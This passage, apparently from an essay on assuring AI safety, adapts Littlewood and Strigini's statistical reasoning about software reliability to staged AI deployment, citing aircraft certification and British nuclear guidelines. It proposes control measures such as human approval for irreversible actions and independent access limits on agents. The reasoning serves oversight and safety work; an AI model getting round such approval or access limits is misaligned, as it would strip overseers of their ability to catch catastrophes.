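Claims about the future should cover a limited period and amount of use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. A new type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to support a claim about the hundreds of millions it may make in service. But together with good evidence from the software's development, the test flights may support a claim about the first six months with a small fleet. Safe operation in those months then helps to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

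After a month with no recorded catastrophe, the assistant has a 97% chance of avoiding one over the next million conversations and a 75% chance over the next 10 million, according to Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior beliefs. The developer could therefore introduce a risky new tool to a few users first. This only works if the developer would notice a catastrophe among those users, since otherwise it would keep giving the tool to more people after one had happened.

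When no feasible record could show that a system is as safe as a regulator needs it to be, the alternative is to make safety depend less on that system. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never allowed assessors to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. A plant that needed a lower probability had to have separate safety mechanisms. For an AI agent, a regulator could require human approval for irreversible actions, or an independent limit on what the agent can access.
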